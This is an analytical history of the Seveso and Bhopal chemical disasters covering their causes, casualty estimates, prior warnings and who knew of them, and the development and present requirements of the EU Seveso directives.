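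Kenneth Bloch, a reliability engineer, has since proposed that someone connected a hose to the tank by mistake. Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, trace the mistake to the plant's leaking transfer pumps. To avoid using them, operators closed the tank's vent valve and pushed the MIC out with nitrogen. That nitrogen had previously flowed through the vent pipes and kept out damp air. The pipes were carbon steel, which was cheaper than the stainless steel in Union Carbide's standard, and without the nitrogen they rusted. The rust turned MIC vapour into solid trimer, which stopped the valves from closing properly. Staff got into the habit of washing the trimer out with water.

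By December the vent valve on tank 610 was probably clogged, which would explain why the tank would not hold pressure. Bloch thinks the night crew tried to flush the vent valve with only one closed valve between the hose and the methyl isocyanate (MIC), and that this second valve leaked too. Operators at Bhopal were used to removing a gauge to make room for a hose, so the missing gauge can be explained without sabotage.

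This account explains more of the evidence than the other two, but Bloch inferred it from the state of the valves and the problem facing the crew. The water may also have entered the tank before that night. Gustin notes that the tank's contents had not circulated since the refrigeration stopped, so water could have lain in a separate layer for a long time before reacting.

### The night outside the fence

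Bhopal had about 800,000 inhabitants. The plant was less than two kilometres from the railway station, and shantytowns stood against the plant's fence. Most of their residents had arrived after the plant, attracted by work and water, and in May 1984 the state government had made them the legal owners of their plots.

The night air was still and cool near the ground, so the heavy gas stayed low as a light wind carried it south-east over the shantytowns. People woke with burning eyes, coughing and vomiting, and did not know what was happening. A neighbour who woke the family of Nazia Farooqui, then a baby, thought a riot had broken out. Many ran outside straight into the gas. According to a United Nations University account, the police told people to run, when lying on the floor indoors with a wet cloth over the face would have protected them better.

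The plant's siren sounded shortly before 1 am, but the operators switched it off after five minutes, as company procedure required, and did not sound it for the public again until 2.30 am, when the release was nearly over. The plant manager learned of the leak from the city magistrate at 1.45 am. Police who telephoned the plant got no useful information, and four buses kept for evacuations never left the site. About 120 workers at the plant received an evacuation order, and most fled upwind. Ayres and Rohatgi report that none of them died. They believe that a loudspeaker van telling residents to breathe through wet cloths would have saved hundreds or thousands of lives.

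Stationmaster Harish Dhurve and other railway workers died while trying to stop more trains from arriving. Thousands of casualties overwhelmed the hospitals, where doctors did not know what the gas was or how to treat its effects. Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024) accuses Union Carbide of withholding what it knew about MIC's toxicity. The company also denied that the cloud could have contained hydrogen cyanide, a question that affected the choice of treatment. Nearly 400,000 people fled the city that night and in the following days.

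### Counting the dead and injured

Published death tolls range from under 2,000 to 25,000. IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database* gives one low official figure, 2,153, and mentions unofficial estimates above 16,000.

| Deaths | Who gave the figure, and when | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,750–2,500 | Two academics, 1987 | Early estimate | Ayres and Rohatgi |
| 2,259 | Madhya Pradesh state government | Immediate deaths | French Ministry for Sustainable Development |
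| 3,787 | Madhya Pradesh state government | All confirmed deaths | French Ministry for Sustainable Development |
| 15,248 | Government of India, Supreme Court affidavit, 2006 | Deaths as a direct result of the gas | Loss Prevention Bulletin |
| Up to 10,000 | Amnesty International, 2024 | First three days | Amnesty International |
| More than 22,000 | Amnesty International, 2024 | All deaths so far | Amnesty International |

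Estimates of the death toll differ partly because they cover different periods. A survivor who died of lung failure in 1990 belongs in the total but not in a count of the first night's deaths, and writers often confuse the two. The National Research Council, for example, reports close to 3,800 people killed immediately, but this appears to be the state's figure for all confirmed deaths.

The immediate death toll is uncertain. No one knew how many people lived in the shantytowns, officials had no list of residents to check against, and many survivors fled. The state's figure of 2,259 deaths is best read as a minimum. Amnesty's estimate of 10,000 may be closer to the truth, but no one can now confirm it.

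It is hard to determine which later deaths the gas caused, because lung disease and tuberculosis also kill people in poor districts that were not exposed, and researchers lost track of most of the survivors they tried to follow. The government submitted its figure of 15,248 deaths in the compensation litigation, so it probably reflects the deaths that officials accepted as valid claims. It would omit deaths in families without documents and may include some deaths from other causes. Early research could not settle the question publicly because officials restricted the publication of health findings while the court cases continued, according to ICMR, India's medical research council.

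Counts of the injured vary even more, from 50,000 in Ayres and Rohatgi's paper to 554,895 in the 2006 affidavit. The larger number covers everything from passing irritation to permanent disability. Officials at first classed some lung injuries as minor, but these proved permanent. Amnesty's figure of more than 570,000 people exposed is almost exactly the affidavit's total of dead and injured, so it is probably a count of accepted claims, and more people may have breathed the gas.

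The death tolls probably leave out pregnancies lost after the leak. Amnesty cites a 1987 study of 865 women who lived within a kilometre of the plant. It found that 43.8 per cent of pregnancies exposed to the gas did not end in a live birth, three to four times the normal rate.

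## How much was known before the two accidents, and by whom?

People who blame the two companies often argue that the hazards had been common knowledge for decades. Whether that is fair depends on which knowledge they mean. Someone could know that a substance was dangerous without knowing that the reaction that makes or consumes it could run away. They could know both and still not see that a particular plant was vulnerable, or how many people a release from it could hurt. A doctor who treated TCP workers for chloracne, for instance, could be sure that something in the plant was highly toxic and have no idea that a reactor might burst.

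### Earlier accidents in TCP plants

Other TCP manufacturers had lost control of reactors before ICMESA did. The US Veterans Administration's *Review of Literature on Herbicides, Including Phenoxy Herbicides and Associated Dioxins* (1981) lists six explosions before Seveso, plus one poisoning during steam-cleaning. The agency took an interest because TCDD had contaminated herbicides that US forces used in Vietnam. The table adds case counts from IARC's *Polychlorinated Dibenzo-para-Dioxins*, a review by the World Health Organization's cancer research agency.

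| Year | Plant | Event | People harmed | Medical account in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Monsanto, Nitro, United States | Runaway reaction | 122 with chloracne (IARC); 228 affected (Veterans Administration) | 1973 |
| 1953 | BASF, Ludwigshafen, West Germany | Explosion | 113 with chloracne (IARC); 55 affected (Veterans Administration) | 1972 |
| 1956 | Rhône-Poulenc, Grenoble, France | Steam-cleaning of TCP equipment | 17 | 1956–1958 |
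| 1962 | Unnamed plant, Italy | Explosion | Unknown | Only in reviews, from 1978 |
| 1963 | Philips-Duphar, Amsterdam, Netherlands | Explosion | 44–50 | 1974 |
| 1966 | Rhône-Poulenc, Grenoble, France | Explosion | Unknown | 1968 |
| 1968 | Coalite, Bolsover, England | Explosion | One dead, 79 with chloracne | 1972–1973 |

The higher figure for Nitro probably includes workers who fell ill from ordinary production rather than the accident. One early list classifies a possible eighth case, at Kansas City in 1975, as an explosion, but later lists classify it as routine exposure.

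The accounts cover skin disease much better than what went wrong in the reactor. Suskind (1985), in *Chloracne, "the hallmark of dioxin intoxication"*, describes a TCP runaway reaction whose details match the Nitro accident. *Dioxin(-like)-Related Biological Effects through Integrated Chemical-wide and Metabolome-wide Analyses*, a much later study of Dutch herbicide workers, identifies the vessel that exploded in the Netherlands in 1963 as an autoclave, a sealed pressure reactor. The medical literature otherwise contains little that an engineer could have used.

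TCP plants could also poison people without exploding. If a reactor got hot enough to form TCDD but not hot enough to cause a runaway reaction, the only sign was an outbreak of chloracne. At Dow's plant in Midland, Michigan, 49 of 61 men in TCP production developed it in 1964. Dow afterwards set a limit of one part per million for TCDD, and Diamond Alkali in New Jersey cut the TCDD in its herbicide from 10–25 parts per million to one. So some manufacturers knew enough about the by-product to control it years before Seveso.

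### When the knowledge reached print

At Nitro in 1949 no one knew what had made the workers ill. After the 1953 accident, BASF's investigators tested each known ingredient of the TCP distillate, and none caused acne. They then synthesised possible contaminants and found several that did, including TCDD. In Hamburg, where workers had fallen ill in 1954, one investigator put TCDD on his own skin and developed the same sores. German dermatologists published the link between TCDD and the acne in 1957, 19 years before the ICMESA disc opened.

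Accounts of the explosions took longer to appear in print. ICMESA began making TCP in 1969, according to Hailwood. A careful literature search that year would have found the German work on dioxin and the French papers on Grenoble, but not medical accounts of Nitro, Ludwigshafen, Amsterdam or Bolsover, which appeared only between 1972 and 1974. Most of these papers were in journals for dermatologists and works doctors, where a process engineer had little reason to look. The phrase "known for decades" is therefore accurate for the companies that had the accidents, but not for the open literature.

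An engineer in 1969 might also have thought that ICMESA had chosen the safer process. Gustin counts four incidents before Seveso in an older method that used methanol at about 20 bar. In that method, some of the caustic soda dissolved only during the reaction, which released extra heat, and the operators could not cool the vessel by letting solvent boil off and condense. ICMESA used glycol and xylene at atmospheric pressure, and Gustin considers these solvents a sound choice.

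By 1976 this defence was much weaker, because of what Coalite's staff and doctors had published about Bolsover. That explosion came near the end of the reaction, as at Seveso, whereas the one in Amsterdam came near the beginning. *Formation of 2,3,7,8-tetrachlorodibenzodioxin* (Milnes, 1971), a paper in *Nature* from Coalite's works, reported that TCDD forms when heat breaks down the sodium salt of TCP, the product of ICMESA's first reaction step. A chemist at Givaudan could have learned this from the full title alone. The Veterans Administration cites a 1973 medical paper on Bolsover for the finding that tetrachlorobenzene and glycol, both of which ICMESA used, start to give off heat above 225 °C, and that an explosion can follow unless someone lowers the temperature.

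The accidents also showed how hard TCDD is to remove. None of the 13 men who survived the Bolsover explosion developed chloracne. The 79 people who did had worked in the building afterwards, when the company believed it was clean. Three years later, two more men developed severe chloracne from a salvaged piece of equipment, though chemists could detect no TCDD on it. Philips-Duphar gave up on cleaning its factory, took it apart, set pieces of it in concrete and sank them in the Atlantic.

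### What Givaudan had not looked up

In 1859 Wurtz heated glycol with caustic potash to 250 °C and obtained hydrogen and potassium oxalate. In 1904 Nef heated it with caustic soda at 230–284 °C and obtained hydrogen and many other products. Gustin cites both experiments, but they are limited evidence that the danger was known. An engineer could not have learned from a list of products how much heat the mixture gives off or how long a hot batch can safely stand, and both men worked well above ICMESA's temperatures. The old papers did give a reason to run a test, since a mixture that makes hydrogen at 250 °C may start making it at a lower temperature. Gustin puts the start at about 150 °C, slightly cooler than the batch that the operators abandoned.

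Jörg Sambeth, Givaudan's technical director at the time of the Seveso accident, later wrote that the company had done no serious literature research. It had never made phenols, and it did not ask other manufacturers or professional associations for advice. Its managers did not know how many accidents other companies had had. While developing the process, it made about 40 tonnes of TCP, which Sambeth roughly estimated would have produced some 100 grams of dioxin, and management seems to have had no record of where the dioxin went. Sambeth also wrote that top management took two years to act on a very critical internal report on the state of the factory, written by early 1970.

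Sambeth had a reason to spread the blame, since the Milan appeal court had upheld his conviction, and his account does so by placing the main errors years earlier and higher up in the group. But the point about other manufacturers fits what happened in July 1976. Roche could evidently find the right people once it tried, because within two weeks of the release Coalite, BASF, Philips-Duphar, Chemie Linz and Dow had given it the advice to evacuate.

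The firm's reliance on temperature control shows that it knew TCDD was dangerous and that heat produced it. But it seems not to have thought seriously about the temperature control failing.

The company has a good defence on the exact trigger. Sambeth maintained that no one could have foreseen the chain of events inside the reactor, and no one had described it at the time. T. G. Theofanous presented the hot-wall explanation at a colloquium in Frankfurt in November 1980, according to the references in Hay's 1982 account of the accident, and published it the following year. Prosecution documents also contain the undisputed claim that operators had never before left the reactor in that state.

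Hailwood accepts both points but answers that anyone who had considered how the staff really worked would have seen that they might stop a batch partway. That seems right. A tank to catch whatever came through the bursting disc would have worked regardless of what started the reaction, so ICMESA needed to know only that the batch could run away, which was already in print.

### Warnings at Bhopal

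Union Carbide understood MIC far better than Givaudan understood TCP. It had made MIC at Institute, West Virginia, since the mid-1960s, and it presented itself in India as the world's only producer, according to *Hazard Concerns* (Tyabji, 2012). The company warned in its 1976 handling manual that water in a tank of MIC would react slowly at first and then violently, and that the pressure would rise. It also warned that some metals, including iron, could make MIC react with itself. Investigators later found that water and iron had driven the reaction in tank 610.

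The company's records also contain early doubts about the technology. According to a 1972 internal memo quoted by Tyabji, the MIC unit at Institute had run for only 448 days since late 1965 (less than a quarter of the time), and almost every item in it had failed. The memo is evidence that the unit was unreliable, not that it was prone to a runaway reaction, and Bhopal's design included some later improvements. But when a unit keeps breaking down, workers have to keep opening pipes that have held poison.

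During the design stage, the managers of the Indian subsidiary wanted to store only as much MIC as the pesticide unit needed. The American parent wanted large tanks, partly because it hoped to sell MIC to other customers in Asia and partly because its engineers could copy the design of the tanks at Institute. The parent won. The Indian managers may have been thinking about cost as much as safety, but before the tanks were built, the companies had the option of storing far less MIC.

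Union Carbide's manual also prohibited staff from relying on the vapour's tear-gas effect to detect leaks, but Tyabji reports that Bhopal's managers did so. The plant's workers therefore knew better than anyone how often MIC escaped, but they had learned from stinging eyes that leaks were a nuisance from which people recovered, which was wrong on the night of the disaster.

Some earlier leaks at the Bhopal plant had been serious. In December 1981 Ashraf Khan, a worker there, died after exposure to phosgene during maintenance. Another phosgene leak put more than twenty workers in hospital in January 1982, and MIC escaped in February and October of that year.

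In May 1982 three engineers from the American parent company inspected the plant. They reported that equipment failure, operating errors or maintenance problems could release toxic material from the phosgene and MIC units and the storage area. They criticised the upkeep of safety valves and instruments and the turnover of trained staff, but said they had found no imminent danger. The company later said that its Indian subsidiary had dealt with nearly all of their recommendations before the disaster. Even if it had, the state of the safeguards in December 1984 shows that new faults had developed by then.

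Union Carbide, the parent company, received a more exact warning about its own plant at Institute. In September 1984, after a survey of the MIC unit there, its safety staff wrote that a runaway reaction could occur in the storage tanks and that operators might not respond in time to prevent a catastrophic tank failure. The company did not pass this warning on to Bhopal.

Outside the company, the clearest warning came from Rajkumar Keswani, a local journalist who had known Ashraf Khan and began to investigate after Khan's death. In three articles in the small Hindi weekly *Rapat* in September and October 1982, Keswani told the people of Bhopal that they were living on the edge of a volcano. That December, the state's labour minister assured the assembly that the factory was no danger to the city and was not a stone that one could simply move elsewhere. Keswani repeated his warning in June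 1984 in *Jansatta*, a national daily.

In the company's defence, Gustin points out that no such disaster had happened before, and that the American engineers who designed the plant in the 1970s did not regard a large stock of toxic material as a hazard in itself. But he also calls the scenario "very simple and common", because isocyanates often meet washing water when a plant is shut down, and he lists valves and pumps that exploded in this way. Some of those cases may be later than Bhopal. Still, tank 610 differed from those valves and pumps mainly in how much material it held, which Union Carbide had decided.

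### Who knew what

The table sets out who held each piece of knowledge on the eve of each accident. Some entries are inferences from how people behaved.

| Knowledge | Seveso, July 1976 | Bhopal, December 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| The substance is dangerous | Givaudan and ICMESA's managers knew. The workers returned on the Monday after the release, which suggests that they did not. Officials and residents did not know what the plant made. | The parent and the plant's managers knew. Workers knew that MIC hurt, but probably not that it could kill on this scale. Doctors, police and most residents did not know what it was. |
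| The reaction can run away | Other TCP manufacturers knew from experience, and readers of the 1973 Bolsover paper could have known. Givaudan had apparently not looked. | The parent knew and had put it in writing. The control room staff did not recognise it when it began. |
| This plant is vulnerable | The disc's manufacturer had recommended a catch vessel, and the group had its critical report of 1970. The fire service knew only that ICMESA would not describe its process. | The 1982 inspectors, the parent and the plant's managers knew of serious weaknesses, and so did many workers. Keswani had told the public and the state government. |
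| How many people a release could hurt | There is no record that anyone had made an estimate. | There is no record that anyone had made an estimate. Keswani feared for the whole city. |

The last row is the emptiest, although the facts for a rough estimate existed in both places. In earlier TCP accidents, most of the TCDD had stayed inside the factory. The Veterans Administration puts the amount released into the hall in Amsterdam at 30–200 grams, close to the lower estimates for Seveso. There was also evidence of what TCDD could do outdoors. In 1975 researchers described the poisoning of people and animals in Missouri, where contaminated waste oil had been sprayed on horse arenas in 1971. ICMESA's vent opened through the roof, with houses nearby. Someone who put these facts together could have seen that an accident like Amsterdam's would contaminate a neighbourhood, though not how many hectares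 or how badly.

At Bhopal the danger was easier to work out. The managers knew how many tonnes of MIC they had and how its vapour behaved, and anyone at the plant could see the shantytowns from the fence. The state government decided who could live beside the tanks, but it knew the least about what was in them.

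## How did Europe come to legislate, and what does the Seveso law require now?

British factory inspectors were worried about major accidents before Britain had suffered a large one. In the 1960s they watched chemical plants grow at home and studied accidents abroad, and the chief inspector published their concerns in the annual reports for 1967 and 1971. Williams, an HSE official, gives this account in *Major Hazards*. In France, a sphere of liquefied petroleum gas burst at Feyzin in 1966 and killed 17 people. Britain introduced no general law on major hazards until after an explosion in Britain.

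### Flixborough and the British plan

The Nypro works at Flixborough, in eastern England, made an ingredient of nylon from cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The cyclohexane flowed through a row of six reactors. In the spring of 1974 engineers found a crack in the fifth reactor, removed the reactor and connected the fourth and sixth with a temporary pipe, which Williams calls badly designed. On 1 June the pipe gave way. Pressure had kept the cyclohexane liquid at about 155 °C, well above its normal boiling point of 81 °C, so much of it turned to vapour as it escaped. The vapour cloud ignited and exploded.

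The blast killed 28 people at the works and damaged 1,821 houses, shops and factories. According to Duffield, a nearby steelworks also lost its coolant, which could have led to another serious accident.

HSE responded by setting up an expert group, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, which proposed a three-part strategy. Operators would tell the authorities about any site where they held more than a set quantity of a listed substance. They would then work out what could go wrong and choose precautions based on the results. Finally, planners would keep homes away from dangerous sites, and operators and local authorities would prepare for an emergency and warn the neighbours.

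The committee published this strategy in September 1976, two months after the release at Seveso. But it had started work because of Flixborough, and its proposals would probably have been much the same without Seveso.

The British government meant to carry out the plan in stages. Regulations of 1982 required operators to notify HSE of their sites. Further regulations were to require a detailed hazard survey from anyone holding at least ten times the notification quantity, but the European Commission's plan for a directive overtook them. British officials then tried to make the directive as close as possible to their own scheme. Williams credits them with a major influence on it. As an HSE official he may be partial, but the Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (2012) also reports that the committee's work influenced the directive.

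### Laws in other countries

France passed a new law on hazardous and polluting installations on 19 July 1976, nine days after the Seveso release, though Parliament had clearly prepared it earlier. The law replaced a permit system derived from an 1810 decree, and a 1977 decree required applicants to submit a study of the dangers their plant posed. In 1980, a West German ordinance required operators of certain plants to prepare a safety analysis. The Netherlands, Britain and Italy had told the Commission that they were planning their own laws.

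By the end of the 1970s, several governments had accepted that operators should analyse possible accidents in advance. The Commission added a common set of duties for all the member states, including those that had no plans to legislate.

### Three years of negotiation

The Commission of the European Communities' *Proposal for a Council Directive on the major accident hazards*, presented in July 1979, cites Seveso and Flixborough as examples, along with a propylene explosion that killed 14 people at Beek in the Netherlands in 1975 and a release of arsenic compounds at Manfredonia in southern Italy in 1976. Seveso had a particular political effect, because the European Parliament pressed for legislation after it.

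The Commission also needed a legal basis, and the treaty that founded the European Economic Community gave the Community no specific power over the environment. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive on the major-accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1982) therefore relies on two general articles of the treaty. Article 100 allowed the Council, which represents the member governments, to bring national laws closer together where differences between them affected the common market. Article 235 allowed it to pursue a Community aim when the treaty had not provided the necessary powers. Part of the official case for the directive was therefore that uneven safety rules might distort competition between manufacturers.

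Both articles required a unanimous vote, which allowed France to hold up the directive. The Commission's draft had not mentioned any duties towards neighbouring countries, but Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg insisted on adding them, with the European Parliament's support. According to the Institute for European Environmental Policy, the French government feared that accepting these duties would make it hard to resist similar ones for its nuclear power stations, which the directive did not cover. The governments agreed on the broad outline within a year but took another 18 months to settle this point.

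Environment ministers reached a compromise on 3 December 1981 (Hansard, 1981). A government would have to give other countries concerned the same information it gave its own residents, and the countries would consult each other through their ordinary bilateral relations. France accepted a duty to inform and consult its neighbours, but they gained no veto over French plants. The Council formally adopted the directive on 24 June 1982.

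The British government supported the directive in principle. In June 1980 a minister, Patrick Mayhew, asked the House of Commons to welcome that support, although a Commons committee had reported some anxieties about the proposal (Hansard (1980)). The government's main objection was to the word "environment", because it wanted the directive to cover only substances that directly harm people.

Britain failed to keep serious danger to the environment out of the definition of a major accident, but the annexes were closer to what it wanted. Their general criteria for a dangerous substance were toxicity to rats, flammability and explosiveness, so a chemical that was deadly to fish but met none of these criteria did not count as dangerous under them.

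### Would the first directive have covered the Seveso plant?

The 1982 directive required every operator it covered to take the measures necessary to prevent major accidents and to be able to prove to the authorities that it had identified the hazards. Operators with larger quantities of listed substances also had to submit a detailed written account of the plant, how a major accident could happen and their emergency arrangements. British regulations called this document a safety report. The authorities had to ensure that the surrounding area had an emergency plan and that people who might be affected knew what to do.

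Safety reports took a lot of work to write and assess. British firms argued with HSE about how much detail to include, whether they had to calculate the probability of an accident, and whether HSE would make them fit new safety devices to old plants. Governments had expected this work, and Williams writes that the negotiators limited the directive's scope to save scarce resources, accepting that some sites outside it could still cause a major accident. Existing plants had until July 1989, thirteen years after Seveso, to submit the full information, and governments could choose to have plants submit it only when asked.

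ICMESA might have escaped the directive's fuller duties, though the basic ones would still have applied. The threshold for TCDD was 1 kg. Sambeth's rough estimate of 100 grams of dioxin in 40 tonnes of TCP implies about 5 grams in a normal batch, so the plant could have reached a kilogram only through a runaway reaction. The directive covered by-products, but only where someone had recognised that the process might involve them in the listed quantity. Givaudan seems not to have thought seriously about a runaway reaction, so it might have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report.

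The present law deals with this problem better because it counts substances that an operator could reasonably foresee forming when a process goes out of control. The threshold is still 1 kg, but it now applies to the toxicity-weighted total of all dioxins and the related furans. The lower estimates of the Seveso release would fall below it, but the test is how much could form in the reactor, which may have been about 20 kg. An operator who did the analysis properly should therefore have found that the plant was well above the threshold and covered by the law.

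### What Bhopal and Basel changed

Europe put methyl isocyanate (MIC) on its list of hazardous substances in 1982, two years before Bhopal, with a threshold of one tonne. The tank that leaked at Bhopal held 41 times that amount. In March 1987 the Council lowered the thresholds for several toxic substances. The table shows the quantity of each substance at which the fuller duties apply to a plant that processes it.

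| Substance | 1982 | 1987 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIC | 1 tonne | 150 kg | 150 kg |
| Phosgene | 20 tonnes | 750 kg | 750 kg |
| Chlorine | 50 tonnes | 25 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| TCDD | 1 kg | 1 kg | 1 kg, including related compounds |

The Institute for European Environmental Policy treats this amendment as a result of Bhopal. *Council Directive 87/216/EEC of 19 March 1987 amending Directive 82/501/EEC* does not mention the disaster and refers to a review of the lists that the first directive had already scheduled for January 1986. So Europe would have revised its thresholds anyway. But the choice of substances suggests that Bhopal did influence the result. The plant there used both MIC and phosgene, and phosgene's threshold fell the most, to less than a twenty-fifth of the old figure.

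The next amendment followed a fire in November 1986 at a warehouse of the chemical firm Sandoz in Basel, Switzerland. Water from the fire hoses washed pesticides and mercury into the Rhine. Duffield reports that the pollution killed more than half a million fish and contaminated drinking water in countries downstream. The 1982 directive had covered separate storage of only nine substances or groups of substances. *Council Directive 88/610/EEC of 24 November 1988 amending Directive 82/501/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1988) extended that coverage to whole categories, such as toxic and explosive materials, whether in tanks or packages.

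The 1988 amendment also strengthened the public's right to information. The first directive required governments to inform people who might be affected "in an appropriate manner", which let them do little. The amendment listed what residents must be told, including the nature of the hazard, how they would hear of an accident and how to behave, and required the authorities to supply this information without being asked. Its preamble cites a request for a review that the Council made in the same month as the Basel fire, but does not mention Basel.

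### Seveso II and the attention to management

Britain had wanted a complete rewrite for years, and its officials complained that the directive was badly worded and its lists too complicated. According to Williams, the Commission agreed but did little until 1989, when ministers adopted a French proposal to add controls on land use. The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), known as Seveso II, links these controls to Bhopal and to Mexico City, where explosions at a gas depot two weeks before Bhopal had killed hundreds of people living nearby. Writing in 1992, Williams expected the new directive in early 1993, but the Council did not adopt it until December 1996, and its duties became binding in February 1999.

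The accident reports that the Commission had collected by then under the first directive indicated that most major accidents stemmed from poor management. The European Parliament's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances* (1994) cites an official analysis of some 70 accidents, which found that existing knowledge and proper management could have prevented about 95 per cent of them. The figure is easy to reach with hindsight, since an investigator who knows how an accident happened can nearly always find a precaution that would have stopped it. But the finding gave the Commission a reason to regulate how firms manage safety as well as what equipment they install.

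Seveso II therefore required every operator to have a written policy for preventing major accidents, and larger sites to have a management system to carry it out. It also replaced the separate rules for processing and storage with a single test, the quantity of dangerous substances on the whole site. Broad hazard categories replaced most of the 178 named substances, so a new chemical would be covered as soon as it was officially classified. One new category covered substances that harm aquatic life, which closed the gap that Britain had wanted to keep in 1982.

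### Three more accidents, and a revision without one

Accidents in 2000 and 2001 exposed further gaps in the law. At Baia Mare in Romania, a pond of mining waste burst and released about 100,000 cubic metres of water contaminated with cyanide and heavy metals into rivers that flow to the Danube. At Enschede in the Netherlands, a fireworks explosion killed 22 people. At Toulouse in France, 30 people died when ammonium nitrate exploded in a warehouse.

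An amendment in 2003 responded to all three. It extended the law to ponds and dams for mining waste if they contained enough of a dangerous substance. Part of the problem with fireworks was how the law classified them. Duffield explains that Seveso II had sorted explosives by how easily they ignite, which put all fireworks in one group. The amendment adopted the transport rules' distinction between a load that would explode all at once and one that would mainly burn.

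The ammonium nitrate at Toulouse was waiting to go back for reprocessing because it did not meet its specification. The law now lists such material separately, and a site enters the lower tier with 10 tonnes of it, compared with 1,250 tonnes of ordinary high-nitrogen ammonium nitrate fertiliser. The low figure makes sense because rejected material may not behave as the product's safety tests predict.

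The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), or Seveso III, is the latest full revision and was not a response to an accident. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)781* (2010) explains that the law needed revising because the European Union had changed its system for classifying chemicals, on which the Seveso lists depended. The Commission also used the revision to strengthen inspections and public rights. The directive has applied since 1 June 2015.

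### Which sites does the law cover now?

Seveso III applies to an establishment, meaning the whole site under one operator where dangerous substances reach a set quantity. Each substance or category usually has two thresholds. A site that reaches the lower threshold belongs to the lower tier, and one that reaches the higher threshold belongs to the upper tier, which has more duties. Operators must count the largest quantity they are likely to have at any one time, so they cannot leave out a tank just because it is empty during an inspection.

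The law does not cover military sites, radiation hazards, most mining, offshore oil and gas, or landfill. It also excludes most transport, including pipelines between sites, so a tank of chlorine can come under the directive at a factory and under other rules on the road.

Many sites hold several substances, each just below its threshold. A summation rule stops them from escaping the law in this way. For each substance, the operator divides the quantity on site (q) by the threshold (Q) and adds up the results:

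q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

If the sum is 1 or more using the upper-tier thresholds, the site is upper tier. If not, the operator repeats the calculation with the lower-tier thresholds to see whether the site is lower tier. Operators calculate separate sums for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and hazards to the aquatic environment, and a site falls into a tier if any one of these sums reaches 1.

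A hypothetical site holds 8 tonnes of substances in the most toxic category, 100 tonnes in the next category and 40 tonnes of flammable gas. The thresholds in the table come from the annex to the European Parliament and Council's directive.

| Substance | On site (tonnes) | Upper-tier threshold (tonnes) | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acutely toxic, category 1 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Acutely toxic, category 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.50 |
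| Flammable gas | 40 | 50 | 0.80 |

The health sum is 0.90 and the physical sum is 0.80. The operator does not add the two, so the site stays in the lower tier, even though a gas fire might well burst the toxic tanks. If the operator brings in 5 tonnes of chlorine, which has an upper-tier threshold of 25 tonnes, the health sum rises by 0.20 to 1.10 and the site moves to the upper tier.

With only 2 tonnes of chlorine, the sum would be 0.98 and the site's legal status would not change. The rule gives firms a reason to hold less of a dangerous substance, especially at sites close to a threshold. A firm far above the threshold can halve its stock and still have the same duties.

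Seveso III sets the MIC threshold at 150 kg, and the Bhopal tank held 41 tonnes, about 273 times that amount. MIC has no separate lower-tier threshold, so a site that reaches 150 kg goes straight to the upper tier. But Seveso III sets no maximum inventory for any substance, so a firm could lawfully store 41 tonnes of MIC if it could show that it had taken all necessary measures.

### What operators must do

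All operators must take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit the harm they do. This is a demanding standard, but the directive leaves operators and national authorities to work out what is necessary at a particular plant. Operators must also be able to prove to the authority at any time that they have taken these measures, so the burden of proof falls on them, which was not the case under the older factory laws.

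The operator must notify the authority of what substances it has, their quantity and form, what it does with them and what lies around the site. The operator of a new site must do this before construction or operation begins. Operators must also report significant changes to their substances or processes in advance. Under this rule, ICMESA could not lawfully have switched to making TCP without telling the authority.

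Each operator must write a major-accident prevention policy that sets out its aims and its managers' responsibilities, and review it at least every five years. An upper-tier operator must carry out the policy through a formal safety management system that covers areas such as training, operating procedures, changes to the plant, emergency planning and audits. A lower-tier operator may use simpler arrangements if they suit its hazards. Before any change that could significantly affect safety, an operator must review its policy, its management system and, if it is upper-tier, its safety report. This rule would have applied to the temporary pipe at Flixborough.

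Upper-tier operators must produce a safety report showing that they have identified their possible major accidents and taken the measures needed to prevent them, and that the plant's design, operation and maintenance are safe and reliable enough. The report must also give the authorities the information they need for emergency and land-use planning. Operators must review it at least every five years, after a major accident, and when new facts, including lessons from near misses, justify it. For a new site, the authority must give the operator its conclusions on the report before construction or operation starts.

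In a safety report, Union Carbide would have had to explain how a scrubber that could treat at most a few tonnes an hour would protect the city from 41 tonnes of MIC. The company probably could not have done so without storing less MIC or building much larger equipment. The report would still have worked only if an inspector was able to spot a weak explanation and willing to reject it.

Upper-tier operators must prepare an internal emergency plan for the site and consult their staff, including long-term contractors, about it. They must test the plan at least every three years.

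### What the authorities must do

National authorities look for groups of sites where an accident at one could set off or worsen an accident at another. Engineers call this a domino effect, and the danger to the steelworks near Flixborough is an example. Operators of these sites must exchange information and account for the combined hazard in their own plans.

Governments must also consider major accidents when they decide where to allow new plants, homes and roads. The Seveso directive requires them to maintain "appropriate safety distances" in the long term, but does not give a figure in metres. French law in 1810 did not specify a distance either, but modern planners have the operator's analysis to work from. Where homes already stand too close, the directive requires extra technical measures at the plant so that the risk does not increase, but does not order anyone to move.

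The authorities must draw up an external emergency plan for each upper-tier site within two years of receiving the operator's information, and must test the plan at least every three years. They can decide that a site needs no external plan, but must give reasons.

The public must have permanent access to basic information about every site, including online. People who could be affected by an accident at an upper-tier site, and nearby schools and hospitals, must receive clear instructions at least every five years without having to ask. In Bhopal this would have meant telling the people in the shantytowns to stay indoors and breathe through a wet cloth. Anyone can ask to see an upper-tier site's safety report and its list of dangerous substances, though the authority may withhold parts for reasons such as commercial secrecy or public security. Residents have a right to comment before officials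 decide on a new site or on new housing near an existing one, and can challenge some of these decisions in court or before a similar body.

Inspectors must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years, unless the authority has set a different timetable after a systematic assessment of the hazards. They must check that the safety report matches the condition of the plant. Within four months of each inspection, the authority must tell the operator what to correct, and it must make sure that the operator does so. If inspectors find an important breach, they must return within six months. By contrast, the three American engineers who inspected the Bhopal plant in 1982 worked for the parent company, and no outside body had to check whether the plant had followed their advice.

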